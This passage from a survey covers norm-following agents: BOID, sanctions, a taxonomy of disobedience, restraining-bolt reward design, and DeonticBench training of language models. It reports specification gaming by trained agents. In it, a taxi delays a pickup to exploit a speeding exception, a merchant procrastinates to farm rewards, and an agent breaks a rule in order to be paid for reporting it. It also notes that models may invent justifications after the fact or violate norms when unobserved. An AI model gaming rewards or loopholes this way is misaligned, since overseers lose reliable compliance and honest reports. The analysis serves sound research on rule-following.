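Swapping the last two sets turns an obedient agent into a selfish one without changing any rule. The selfish agent still reports the laptop because it has no desire that conflicts with reporting. If it also had a desire to keep quiet after taking a laptop, it would not report it.

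If the obedient agent had decided on Thursday to take the laptop, it would take it, because this order applies earlier intentions before obligations. Broersen and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of stability. An agent that puts obligations ahead of intentions would reconsider. Broersen and colleagues always put beliefs first, which leaves six of the 24 possible orders. An agent that put desires before beliefs would engage in wishful thinking, such as planning a long holiday when it can't get time off. One that put obligations before beliefs could conclude that the laptop is in the building because it ought to be.

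The selfish agent's extension contains "takes the laptop" and "reports it", but no record that the agent broke a rule, because the extension omits the blocked obligation. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) instead tracks violations explicitly, so that agents can respond to their own breaches and those of others.

Sometimes an agent has to work out a whole course of action before choosing. In an example that Broersen and colleagues discuss, Al owes one task to Bob and an incompatible one to Chris, and must warn Bob if he decides not to do Bob's task. That task may be trivial, but failing to warn Bob would ruin Al's reputation. The duty to warn arises only once Al has decided not to do Bob's task, so Al would miss it if he compared only the two tasks. The full version of BOID builds several complete extensions and then selects one. Broersen and colleagues list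 some ways to select, including at random, but leave open which to use.

### The steps from reading a norm to repairing a breach

Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, list the abilities that an agent needs in a system with norms and sanctions. Together with repair, they give roughly seven steps, each of which can fail separately. The examples concern the office assistant:

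| Step | What failure might look like |
|---|---|
| Recognising a norm | It reads "Laptops stay in the building" as a description and never mentions a duty |
| Judging that it applies | It accepts a colleague's message as the manager's approval |
| Adopting it | It says that the ban applies, then plans as if there were none |
| Resolving conflicts | It follows a department's permission although the handbook ranks head office's ban higher |
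| Acting | It decides to file a report but sends it to the wrong desk |
| Noticing a violation | It says that everything is in order after the laptop has left |
| Repairing it | It admits the breach and files no report |

A failure at any of the first four steps can have the same visible result, a laptop outside the building. In an explicit design, a programmer can look up which norms the agent stored, which it judged applicable and which one prevailed. A single trained model takes in the handbook and the case and produces an answer, so it merges these four steps and often the action as well. The same network also has to notice and repair a breach, although those steps come later.

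An examiner can ask the model about each step separately, for example whether rule 1 covers this employee. But a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used that judgement when it acted. This is one reason it is hard to tell whether a model misread a rule or disregarded it.

### Preventing violations or punishing them

A designer can secure compliance through regimentation, which makes forbidden acts impossible, or through enforcement, which leaves them possible but attaches sanctions. FORGE regiments an agent from outside by blocking its tool calls. Some BDI designs build regimentation into the agent itself. In one design that Yan and colleagues describe, the agent responds to a prohibition by suppressing every plan that contains the forbidden action.

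*Governing Governance* (2017) raises two objections to regimentation. The designer may be unable to build a barrier that prevents violations, and such a barrier makes no exceptions for emergencies, such as when a driver has to exceed the speed limit.

Regimentation also rests on the assumption that repair duties will never arise. A designer who trusts the barrier has little reason to write a rule like "Anyone who takes a laptop must report it", so an agent that gets through a gap in it has no instructions for what to do next.

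Under enforcement, agents can break norms, so somebody must detect breaches and respond. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe the sanction as a contrary-to-duty obligation that falls on a second agent. Yan and colleagues' programming language can express a chain of such duties. In their example, Alice has three seconds to reach a goal. If she fails and there is no emergency, Bob has two seconds to fine her. If he fails to do so, he is removed from the system. Winikoff and colleagues note that such a chain ends with a punishment that can be forced on the violator, so enforcement ultimately relies on something like regimentation.

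However, a sanction such as a fine does not repair the violation, since it neither brings the laptop back nor informs the IT desk. This distinction matters for the agents in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012), which rank each obligation by the sanction for breaking it. They may knowingly break a norm to protect a more important goal, and they are motivated by avoiding sanctions rather than fulfilling obligations. The office handbook attaches no penalty to failing to report a laptop, so such an agent would have little reason to report it.

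### Four types of disobedience

If agents can break norms, some will do so deliberately, and not always for bad reasons. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, divide intentional violations into four types:

| Type | Example | Publicity | Reason offered | Institution's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Hidden | No justification | Sanction, and check the monitoring |
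| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | Indifferent | A justification | Waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images of breastfeeding to get the ban changed | Public | Why the rule should change | Sanction, and log the case for reform |
| Trolling | A car always speeds so that its owner can show off being able to afford the fines | Public | None | Sanction, and exclude from the reform process |

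The name "justified exception" is misleading because the taxi in Slavkovik and colleagues' procedure still breaks the speed limit. The institution records a breach but waives the fine. When an exception like rule 2 applies, by contrast, taking a laptop home breaks no rule.

A speed camera would record the same thing in three of the four examples, so the institution needs other evidence. For a justified exception, it checks whether the justification is relevant and matches both the agent's account and reliable records, such as sensor data. Civil disobedience requires a public protest and a willingness to accept the sanction. Trolling requires the absence of any reason, along with signs such as boasting or repeated provocation. Unintentional violations are a separate category and require an excuse that the institution accepts. Everything else counts as a direct violation, so an honest mistake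 is classed with deliberate cheating if the agent can't support its excuse.

Slavkovik and colleagues did not test the scheme. The main problem in applying it to language models would probably be that much of the evidence comes from the agent's own account, and a model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything after the fact. Reasons recorded before the act would be somewhat better evidence. Direct violations depend on a low chance of being observed, so an examiner could run the same case with and without visible monitoring and compare the model's behavior.

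The paper also describes how an agent might choose to disobey by adding up weighted reasons for and against each option. In the worked example, civil disobedience beats both obeying and posting the images quietly. This result depends on hand-picked weights, and in either comparison, adding one point to a single weight in favour of the losing option would make that option acceptable too.

### A rescue agent with two duties

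*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tested agent designs for situations in which an assigned task competes with other duties. A user tells a simulated rescue vehicle to save a particular victim, but the vehicle might pass other victims on the way, and it should not enter hazard zones. Each of the 1,000 random scenarios had a 20-by-20-cell grid, five victims, five 4-by-4-cell hazard zones, and a deadline of 45 time units for reaching each victim.

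The five designs differed in whether they stopped for other victims, avoided hazards, and checked that a detour still left time for the assigned rescue. The table shows how often each one saved the assigned victim when crossing a hazard broke the norm but cost no extra time:

| Design | Stops for others | Avoids hazards | Protects the assignment | Saved the assigned victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
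| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent's check made it succeed at the assigned rescue 30 percentage points more often than the otherwise similar utilitarian-deontic agent. The dutiful agent also saved more people overall, an average of 1.54 per scenario against 1.36. When each step into a hazard took five extra time units, the amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6%, while the rates of the deontic and dutiful agents stayed at about 81%.

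These results are weaker evidence about utilitarian reasoning in general than the agents' labels imply. The utilitarian agents compared their situation before and after picking up the nearest extra victim, but did not check whether the assigned victim would then die. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead might have rejected many of these detours.

The three designs that avoid hazards never entered one in the trials. The utilitarian-deontic agent often failed because it abandoned the assigned victim to help others. The deontic and dutiful agents probably failed mostly when the assigned victim was inside a hazard zone. These two agents failed 19% of the time, and the zones would cover about 18% of the grid if they fell at random and could overlap. The dutiful agent thus weighs its assignment against the chance to help others, but treats the hazard rule as absolute. It would leave a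 victim to die one cell inside a zone, where a person might reasonably argue that an exception was justified.

### The case for and against explicit designs

The main objection to explicit designs is that somebody has to write down everything the agent needs to know. *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) formalises an agent that must lock a door after unlocking it. Even without the obligations, this example needs nine axioms to define when actions are possible and what they change.

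Missing knowledge can also produce odd results. In another example from Broersen and colleagues, an agent with an expensive plane ticket to a conference wants a good hotel but ought not to overspend. In the published result, the selfish agent chooses the good hotel and drops the duty not to overspend. But under the algorithm's definition, the agent should adopt both goals, because no rule states that an expensive ticket and a good hotel together exceed the budget, a fact human readers supply without noticing.

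Some designs also leave out parts of a normal rule set. Winikoff and colleagues omit permissions ("may") because they don't constrain behaviour, although a permission can be an exception to a ban. Their design also has trouble with forbidden conditions, such as being on a train without a ticket, because BDI platforms can't predict which plans would lead to them. As a workaround, the design forbids boarding without a ticket.

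Scale is another problem. Alechina and colleagues keep their agents' decisions tractable by assuming that avoiding one serious sanction always matters more than avoiding any number of lesser ones. They show that deliberation becomes intractable without this assumption.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems trained by optimisation lack an internal architecture that norms could govern, and that deployers should manage them as instruments. Even if this is right, a developer can measure whether a model's behaviour matches a rule set.

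The best argument for separate steps is that people can inspect them, and a developer can keep this advantage without writing every rule by hand. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a language-model agent in a group whose members shared their reasoning only with those who followed an unstated norm, such as using a made-up word in place of "because". Agents with only a memory of past discussions mostly failed to learn the norm, even when they used a frontier model. Adding a separate module for norms helped considerably, though part of the gain may have come from telling the agent that a norm existed.

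Three of the four modules wrote down the norm they had inferred, which showed where they went wrong. In one case, the real norm required a single symbol, but individual members also had their own habits. The module's description demanded the symbol, a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish", so it had misidentified the norm before the agent tried to follow it. In another test, the researchers gave other members wordy habits, such as opening with a sonnet, and told the agent to keep its responses within 200 words. This didn't make it more selective. With the strongest model tested, Gemma 4 31B, both task accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. The fourth module imitated examples directly without stating a norm, so there was no description to check when it failed, though it could do well when there were no distracting habits.

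## Reinforcement learning under norms

Reinforcement learning replaces much of the hand-written knowledge in explicit designs with trial and error. An agent acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. The return is the sum of these rewards over time, usually with later ones counting for less. The learned policy is a mapping from situations to actions, and training searches for the one with the highest expected return.

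A norm affects a reinforcement learning agent only if a designer blocks some of the agent's actions or builds the norm into its rewards. Researchers at TU Wien, including Emery Neufeld and Agata Ciabattoni, have tried several ways of doing this. The earlier ones failed on rule structures that logicians already knew to be hard.

### Filtering actions and counting violations

The normative supervisor is a program that sits between the agent and its environment. At each step, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic determines which actions comply with the norms, and the agent can choose only among those. The supervisor worked well in the maze game Pac-Man with rules against eating ghosts. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) cites averages of 0.02 and 0.04 violations.

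The supervisor's weakness is that it judges one action at a time. Suppose a merchant must reach the market before sunset. Every step of a slow route is legal until it is too late to arrive on time. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) points out that an agent under such a supervisor learns to predict rewards but not violations. The agent therefore can't avoid situations where every option breaks a norm, and it has no basis for choosing the least bad option when it reaches one.

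Norm-guided learning, the method of Neufeld (2024), uses the prover to produce training signals instead. In Alcaraz's description, the agent learns to estimate the future reward and future violations of every action. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward among those with low enough expected violations. This lets it look ahead, but the prover has to run each time the agent enters a new state during training. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, called the technique computationally demanding and noted that it neglects temporal norms, such as duties with deadlines.

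Whether an agent can learn duties that arise after a breach depends on how the prover reports violations. For example, an agent might be forbidden to email customer records but required to encrypt any it does email. If the prover only flags actions as non-compliant, encrypted and unencrypted emails get the same penalty. Counting each broken norm separately gives the unencrypted email a larger penalty, because it breaks both norms.

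### One formula for the whole rule set

Temporal logic handles deadlines well, and researchers in safe reinforcement learning often use it to state requirements. A designer can combine all the requirements into one formula and train the agent to maximise the probability of satisfying it, but this approach fails for contrary-to-duty obligations.

AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives a driving example. A car must keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind is closer than that, the car should slow down to leave more room in front. Let D stand for "the vehicle behind is too close" and S for "the car slows down". With G for "always", the joint formula is:

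G¬D ∧ G(D → S)

As in standard deontic logic, the repair duty adds nothing to the primary one, so the formula is equivalent to G¬D. Once another driver comes too close, the probability of satisfying the formula is zero whether or not the car slows down, so training gives it no reason to slow down.

### Rewarding compliance

In 2019, Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt, which rewards a reinforcement learning agent for following rules written as logical formulas. Each rule has its own formula and reward, so an agent that breaks one rule is still rewarded for following another that requires it to repair the breach. But a conditional rule counts as satisfied whenever its condition is false, so the agent also collects rewards for rules that don't apply.

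Neufeld and colleagues worked out how badly this can go. A merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it delivers to the market. It must not take wood from trees, and it receives *r* points at every step where it isn't breaking this norm. Starting in an area full of bandits, it can do one of three things:

- obey the norm and deliver only ore
- deliver both ore and wood
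- stay where it is for 15 steps, pretending to escape, and collect *r* each time

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The merchant then does better by obeying than by taking the wood only if *r* is above 103.1, and better by going to market than by staying put only if *r* is below 60.0. No value of *r* produces the intended behaviour, because the merchant always either ignores the norm or procrastinates.

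A penalty helps because the merchant then earns nothing by staying put. With the same numbers, if the merchant instead loses *r* points for taking wood, any *r* above 103.1 makes obedience the best of the three options.

### Normative restraining bolts

The normative restraining bolt of 2024 works this way. Its formulas describe violations, following Anderson's old idea of defining obligation through violation. F here means "eventually" and U means "until":

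| Type of norm | Example | Violation formula |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional duty | Unload your goods if bandits attack you | F(danger ∧ attacked ∧ ¬unload) |
| Achievement obligation | After leaving home, reach the market before sunset | F(home ∧ (¬market U sunset)) |
| Maintenance obligation | Keep the laptop locked away from closing to opening time | F(closing ∧ (¬opening U ¬locked)) |

A program turns each formula into a small automaton, a machine that follows the trace and registers when a violation has occurred. The agent's new reward at each step is its ordinary reward minus the penalties for the norms it has just violated:

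R′ = R − Σ rᵢ

The automaton then resets, so that a second breach incurs the same penalty as the first. Without the reset, an agent that had already entered one dangerous area would have no reason to avoid another.

An exception adds a reward that cancels the penalty for breaking the rule. If the merchant is forbidden to take wood except when it carries none, taking wood while carrying none triggers both a penalty of 100 and a reward of 100. The merchant can't collect the reward alone, because anything that fits the exception also counts as a violation.

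In the test environment, the merchant crosses a map with trees, rocks and dangerous areas to sell goods at a market. Neufeld and colleagues chose the penalties by hand. With a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload when attacked there, the merchant unloaded in the one area it had to cross and avoided the next one. Under the wood norm and its exception, it took wood exactly once. A penalty of 50 for missing the sunset deadline made it take a shorter, less profitable route.

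### A penalty works as a price

Suppose a designer wants an agent to leave its laptop at the office, and to report it if it does take the laptop. The designer might first try subtracting 3 points for taking the laptop and adding 5 for reporting it. The agent then gets 2 points for taking the laptop and reporting it, but 0 for leaving it, so it learns to take the laptop in order to report it.

Penalties alone put the outcomes in the right order. Here, taking the laptop costs 10, and failing to report it costs another 5:

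| Conduct | Reward for reporting | Penalties only | Penalties only, laptop worth 12 at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the laptop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it and reports it | +2 | −10 | +2 |
| Takes it, no report | −3 | −15 | −3 |

In the last column, having the laptop at home is worth 12 points to the agent, and the outcomes are the same as under the faulty scheme. The agent accepts the 10-point penalty because the laptop is worth more, as a company might treat a parking fine as part of the cost of a delivery. It still reports the laptop, though.

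Raising the penalty to 13 would fix this case, but a designer rarely knows the most an agent could gain from a breach. Alcaraz notes that if rewards have no upper limit, no penalty is guaranteed to be high enough.

### Ranking norms as separate objectives

In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, treated each norm as an objective of its own. The paper won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, a major AI conference. In an ordered restraining bolt, the designer ranks the norms but doesn't choose any penalties. The ranking picks out a learned policy as follows:

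1. Of all possible learned policies, keep those with the fewest expected violations of the top norm.
2. Of those, keep the ones with the fewest expected violations of the next norm, and continue down the ranking.
3. Of what remains, choose the one that does best at the agent's task.

A gain of 12 points, or 12,000, can't buy a violation here, because the task matters only after the norms have narrowed the choice.

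The agent still trains on a single sum of rewards and penalties, but an algorithm now calculates the penalties. It first finds the learned policies that would be best under some combination of penalties. It then looks for the smallest penalties that make the right one, π*, win:

minimise r₁ + … + r_N, subject to w · V(π*) ≥ w · V(π) + ε for every rival π

V(π) lists the expected violations of each norm, as negative numbers, followed by the expected task reward. The weights w are the penalties, followed by a 1 for the task, and ε is a small positive margin. In the laptop example, the algorithm would set the penalty for taking it just above 12. The agent would still trade violations off against reward, but the penalty is calculated to exceed anything it could gain in that environment. If the laptop later became worth 20 at home, the algorithm would have to recalculate the penalty.

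Neufeld and colleagues proved that a learned policy satisfying the ranking always exists and that training to the optimum under the calculated penalties produces such a policy. Without a ranking, this holds only if the norms never conflict. The guarantee applies to a discounted count of violations, in which later violations weigh less, so an agent can improve its score by postponing a violation. Alcaraz advises against such discounting when the task has a fixed end, because it makes distant but inevitable violations seem minor.

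The merchant provided the tests again:

| Norms | Calculated penalties | What the merchant did |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market before sunset (ranked higher); avoid danger | 15.5 and 57.5 | Crossed the one dangerous area in its way and avoided the second |
| Avoid danger; unload if attacked there | 2.9 and 67.7 | Unloaded in the area it had to cross and avoided the second |
| No wood, except when carrying none, from step 15 | 88.1, cancelled by the exception | Passed the first tree and took wood from a later one |

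The size of a penalty doesn't reflect how important the norm is. The sunset norm outranks the danger norm but has the smaller penalty, probably because the agent is already rewarded for reaching the market. The penalty for failing to unload is far larger than the one for entering a dangerous area, evidently because unloading means giving up the cargo. A penalty has to match the temptation to break a norm rather than the seriousness of breaking it, which is one reason people choose penalties badly by hand.

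This method requires a lot of computation. In the worst case, the number of learned policies to consider grows exponentially with the number of states. For a merchant on a small map, calculating the two penalties in the first row took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

### Risk and larger worlds

A strict ranking of norms also works badly when outcomes are uncertain. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk of a collision, so the car never leaves the garage, no matter how many lower-ranked norms or passengers' requests it ignores by staying there.

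Their 2026 version relaxes the ranking. It scores a learned policy by adding its task performance to its compliance with each norm, with each compliance figure multiplied by *b* to the power of the norm's rank. A very large *b* reproduces the strict ranking. With *b* = 10, a big improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a slight loss on a higher one. This lets the car leave the garage, but the method no longer guarantees that lower-ranked gains can never justify a violation.

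Neural networks replaced the lookup tables of the earlier work, and Pac-Man replaced the merchant. Pac-Man wins by eating all the food in a maze, and can earn 200 extra points for eating a ghost at certain moments. The norms forbade eating ghosts, required eating one before reaching 100 points, and required a pause of one turn after eating one. The table gives averages per game for one of the two training methods, PPO:

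| Norms in force | Ghosts eaten | Deadline missed | Pauses missed | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 73% | 3.39 | 85% |
| No ghosts | 0.005 | – | – | 89% |
| One ghost before 100 points (ranked higher); no ghosts | 1.03 | 4% | – | 82% |
| The same, with a pause after eating | 1.10 | 3% | 0.003 | 90% |

A perfect agent would eat exactly one ghost in the last two rows, so PPO came close to the best possible result on both a conflict and a contrary-to-duty obligation. The other method, DQN, did much worse on the conflict without the pause, missing the deadline in 41% of games and winning only 18%.

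Permissions caused a different error, in which the PPO agents became too strict. When the rules allowed Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, these agents ate 0.73 blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.82 when no norms applied, probably because they had trouble telling the ghosts apart. The DQN agents used the permission fully, eating 1.90 blue ghosts per game.

These agents received a list of useful facts, such as the position of each ghost. DQN agents trained on images of the game instead of these facts learned the single norms but failed on the conflict and the repair duty. The penalty for missing the deadline arrives long after the choices that caused it, which made the connection hard to learn.

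The search for penalties also required a lot of computation. The researchers tried 100 combinations for each set of norms and trained five agents on each combination. A run of 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so the sets that needed runs of this length took roughly 2,500 core-hours each, though none had more than three norms.

### Agents that seek out exceptions

Alcaraz built a complete pipeline for norms with exceptions. A simulated taxi on a 10-by-10 grid is banned from driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Models of the taxi company and the police supply arguments about whether each ban applies. For example, the ban on stopping doesn't apply to a taxi on duty, but it applies again if there is a parking spot nearby. After each action, a program works out which bans are in force and gives the agent −1 for each one it has broken. The agent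 never adds its estimates of violations and reward together, so no reward can outweigh an expected violation.

After two million training steps, the taxi earned 77 of the 79 points available to a law-abiding taxi. In a version that penalized waiting only once the taxi had a passenger, it earned the maximum of 140.5 points without any violation, but it did so by exploiting a loophole. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late, and late taxis may speed, so the taxi waited until evening to pick up its passenger.

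Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and proposes recording whether the agent brought about the exception. If it did, failing to do what the norm requires counts against the agent, though less than a real violation. This could discourage the waiting taxi, but it doesn't suit every exception. An employee who asks her manager for written approval to take her laptop home also brings about an exception to rule 1. She is avoiding the norm under Alcaraz's definition, but rule 2 exists to let people do this. Whoever writes the training signal has to know which exceptions people may seek and which they may only use when they arise.

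### Legal reasoning over a learned world model

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) returned to blocking actions in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, but let the system look a few steps ahead. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a 3-by-3 grid. A neural network called a world model predicts the results of each push from camera images. Rules in defeasible deontic logic then determine from these predictions which pushes are legal. The centre cell is forbidden unless a sign is green, and a cube that ends up there illegally must leave.

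Three agents used the same planner and differed only in how they treated the rules. The table shows the results over 400 runs each:

| Treatment of violations | Kept the cube out of the centre when required | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 11.3% | 99.8% |
| Priced, at half a cell's worth of progress | 44.8% | 95.8% |
| Blocked | 65.5% | 66.2% |

The agent penalized for violations broke the rule in more than half its runs, which is consistent with the calculation in the laptop example. Blocking worked better but reduced successes by a third, partly because an illegal move could turn the sign red and freeze the robot.

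Most of the remaining violations came from perception errors. The blocking agent obeyed the full set of rules in 93% of runs when it was given the cube's true position, and in 64.7% when it relied on predictions. Adding a safety margin around the predicted position raised the 64.7% to 88.7%. These errors also triggered repair duties by mistake. The system ordered the blocking agent to leave the centre 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't there.

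The meaning of "in the centre" mattered almost as much. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs, counting either the cube's midpoint or its whole area, and either its full path or only where it came to rest. The blocking agent's compliance with this one rule ranged from 65.5% to 97.8% depending on the reading, and the logic did not specify which reading the drafter intended.

### When the norms change

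A developer may have to change an agent's rule set soon after training, and the methods differ in how much of that training they can keep. The entries below for the supervisor and norm-guided learning are inferred from the design of each method, not from tests.

| Method | Suspending a norm | Adding a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Normative supervisor | Edit the rules | Edit the rules |
| Norm-guided learning | Retrain | Retrain |
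| Normative restraining bolts | Retrain | Retrain |
| Ordered restraining bolts | Set its penalty to zero and perhaps recalculate the others | Train a new estimate of violations |
| Alcaraz's taxi | Change a label in the agent's input | Retrain |
| Waldner and colleagues' robot | Edit the rules | Edit the rules, if the system can already detect the relevant facts |

Ordered restraining bolts allow a norm to be suspended because the agent keeps a separate estimate of future violations for each norm. But those estimates assume that the agent will keep behaving as it did in training. After a suspension, the agent may miss good plans that the norm used to rule out, and the proof of optimality no longer applies.

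In Alcaraz's design, a human operator can mark a norm as "on" or "off". The taxi learned to obey these labels because training randomly switched the speeding ban on and off. The taxi can't respond to a norm that was absent from training.

Waldner and colleagues introduced a new rule mid-run as a test. At the third step, they required the cube to return to its starting cell and revoked any permission for it to be in the centre. This left the cube in the forbidden cell in 152 of 400 runs. Under the repair duty, it was out by the next step in 114 of those, and it returned to its starting cell in 329 of all 400 runs. The robot needed no retraining because the rules were separate from what it had learned.

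### What carries over to language models

None of these studies trained a language model, so their implications for language models are predictions. The faults in the rewards should carry over, because they follow from arithmetic that holds in an environment of any size. If the reward for admitting a mistake is larger than the penalty for making one, a model scores highest by making mistakes and admitting them. A large enough reward for finishing the task will outweigh a fixed penalty for breaking a rule. Whether a particular model learns these strategies depends on what it tries during training.

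The remedies carry over less well. Calculating penalties exactly was already impractical for Pac-Man, and most of the methods assume a program that correctly reports the relevant facts at every step, such as whether a ghost is blue. For an office handbook, those facts include whether a text message counts as written approval. A trainer would probably use another language model to judge this, and its errors could lead to penalties for good conduct, much as the robot had to leave a cell it wasn't in.

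The larger difference is that most of these agents learned a few fixed norms, while a rule-follower has to obey norms that first appear in its prompt. Alcaraz's labels are a small step in that direction, because the agent receives a norm's status as input and that status varies during training. A prompt could do the same for a whole rule set, but only if the rules vary enough during training that a model can't score well by ignoring them.

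## Training language models on written rule sets

To train a language model to follow rules, a developer gathers many cases, pairs each with the rules that apply to it, and trains the model to give the answer those rules require.

### Three training methods

Supervised fine-tuning teaches by imitation. The model gets a prompt x, containing the rules and the case, and a correct answer y. Training raises the probability of each word of the answer, given the prompt and the words before it:

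loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Preference training also uses bad answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each prompt comes with a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻:

loss = −log σ(β log [p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)])

Here p₀ is the model before this stage, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the worse answer to the better one. A trainer can therefore pair an answer that breaks a rule with one that follows it in the same case.

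In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes answers and a program scores them. One common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one of five answers is right and earns 1 point while the others earn 0, the average is 0.2. The right answer's advantage, its difference from that average, is 0.8, and each of the others gets −0.2. If all five earn 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

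### DeonticBench

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests all three methods on real rules. Its 6,232 tasks cover US federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. The model reads the relevant rules and a case, then either answers directly or writes a program in Prolog, a language built on logical rules. Running the program gives the answer.

The table shows the best score among eight general-purpose models on each domain's hard subset, so different cells can belong to different models. Tax bills and baggage fees count as correct if they are within one dollar of the right amount. The other scores are macro-F1, the average of an accuracy-like score for each of the two possible answers.

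| Domain | Tasks | Hard subset | Direct answer | Prolog, no examples | Prolog, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax bills | 100 | 35 | 41.2% | 44.4% | 33.1% |
| Claims about tax (true or false) | 276 | 30 | 70.0 | 52.7 | 48.5 |
| Baggage fees | 300 | 80 | 37.8% | 40.2% | 90.8% |
| Housing (yes or no) | 5,314 | 78 | 32.1 | 46.0 | 46.8 |
| Immigration appeals | 242 | 28 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 63.1 |

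The paper's abstract gives 46.6 as the best housing score, slightly below the 46.8 in its detailed results. GPT-5.2-Codex, one of three coding models tested separately, scored 45.8% on tax bills. The subsets are too small for these differences to matter. The 95% interval for the 44.4% score on tax bills runs from 28.6% to 60.0%.

The choice of hard cases also tilts the comparison against Prolog and against o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers started from cases where at least one of these models had failed at least once when writing Prolog, and human reviewers then removed ambiguous ones. This selection also helps explain the low housing scores. Random guessing would score about 50 on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, but direct answers scored only 17 to 32. Models that do much worse than chance must share some reading that conflicts with the answer key, so either the questions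 mislead the models in a common way or some of the labels are wrong.

Worked examples raised o3's score on baggage fees from 18.5% to 90.8%. All the baggage cases use the same policy, so a program for one passenger already contains much of the program needed for the next. The gain probably came more from copying a good translation of the policy than from reading new rules.

Dou and colleagues classified the errors in hard cases where GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt. In over 90% of the housing cases, the models applied the wrong rule. On tax bills, the most common error was to choose the right rule but encode the facts wrongly, such as a taxpayer's filing status. With worked examples, the only remaining errors in the baggage cases were numerical.

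### What each stage added

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, to write the Prolog programs. For preference training, they used the reference program as the better answer and the untrained model's attempt as the worse one. These are the scores on the hard subsets with worked examples in the prompt:

| Domain | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Plus DPO | Plus GRPO, no DPO | All three |
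|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax bills | 1.3% | 1.3% | 4.1% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| Claims about tax | 29.1 | 41.6 | 43.1 | 44.0 | 54.0 |
| Baggage fees | 15.9% | 53.5% | 58.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Housing | 35.1 | 42.0 | 44.2 | 41.0 | 43.0 |
| Immigration appeals | 10.3 | 35.0 | 45.7 | 40.8 | 46.4 |

Only the gain from fine-tuning on baggage fees clearly exceeds the margin of error. The gains from preference training and reinforcement learning are within it in every case. On claims about tax, the untrained model scored 62.8 when it answered directly, higher than any trained model's Prolog score.

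The design of the reinforcement learning may have limited its results. A program that ran but gave the wrong answer earned 0, while one that crashed could earn up to 0.2 for using the same predicates (named relations) as the reference program. Badly designed rewards for breaches have similar faults. Correct programs were also scarce. At a success rate of 4%, about 80% of five-answer groups would contain no correct program, if the answers were independent. Training also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), although the reference programs average 1,236 tokens for the hard tax bills and 1,350 for housing.

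Reinforcement learning has worked better elsewhere. In *SAT-RL* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B scored 70.0% on logic puzzles after fine-tuning and 97.2% after reinforcement learning with a symbolic solver. The puzzles don't require the model to find the relevant clause in thousands of words of statute. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) covers numerical tax questions from an earlier benchmark, a task closer to DeonticBench. Fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's error on these questions from 8.09 to 3.95, and reinforcement learning reduced it further to 1.75. The error falls as answers get closer to the right amount, so it doesn't show how many tax bills were exactly right.

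### Later scores on the same tasks

In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the statute in a file and let models search it with ordinary command-line tools. On the 35 hard tax bills, Qwen3.5-397B rose from 52.8% to 77.1%, GPT-5.1 from 54.3% to 69.2%, and GPT-5.2 from 30.3% to 60.0%. The tools made smaller models worse. Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34.0% to 11.4%, and many of the open models' attempts ran past the ten-minute limit, which counted as failure. The study did not include housing law or the leading models of late 2026.

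These scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones, because a change in set-up evidently affected scores at least as much as most of the training did. GPT-5.1's direct answers scored 15.9% on tax bills and 28.4% on baggage fees in the first paper, but 54.3% and 86.3% in the second.

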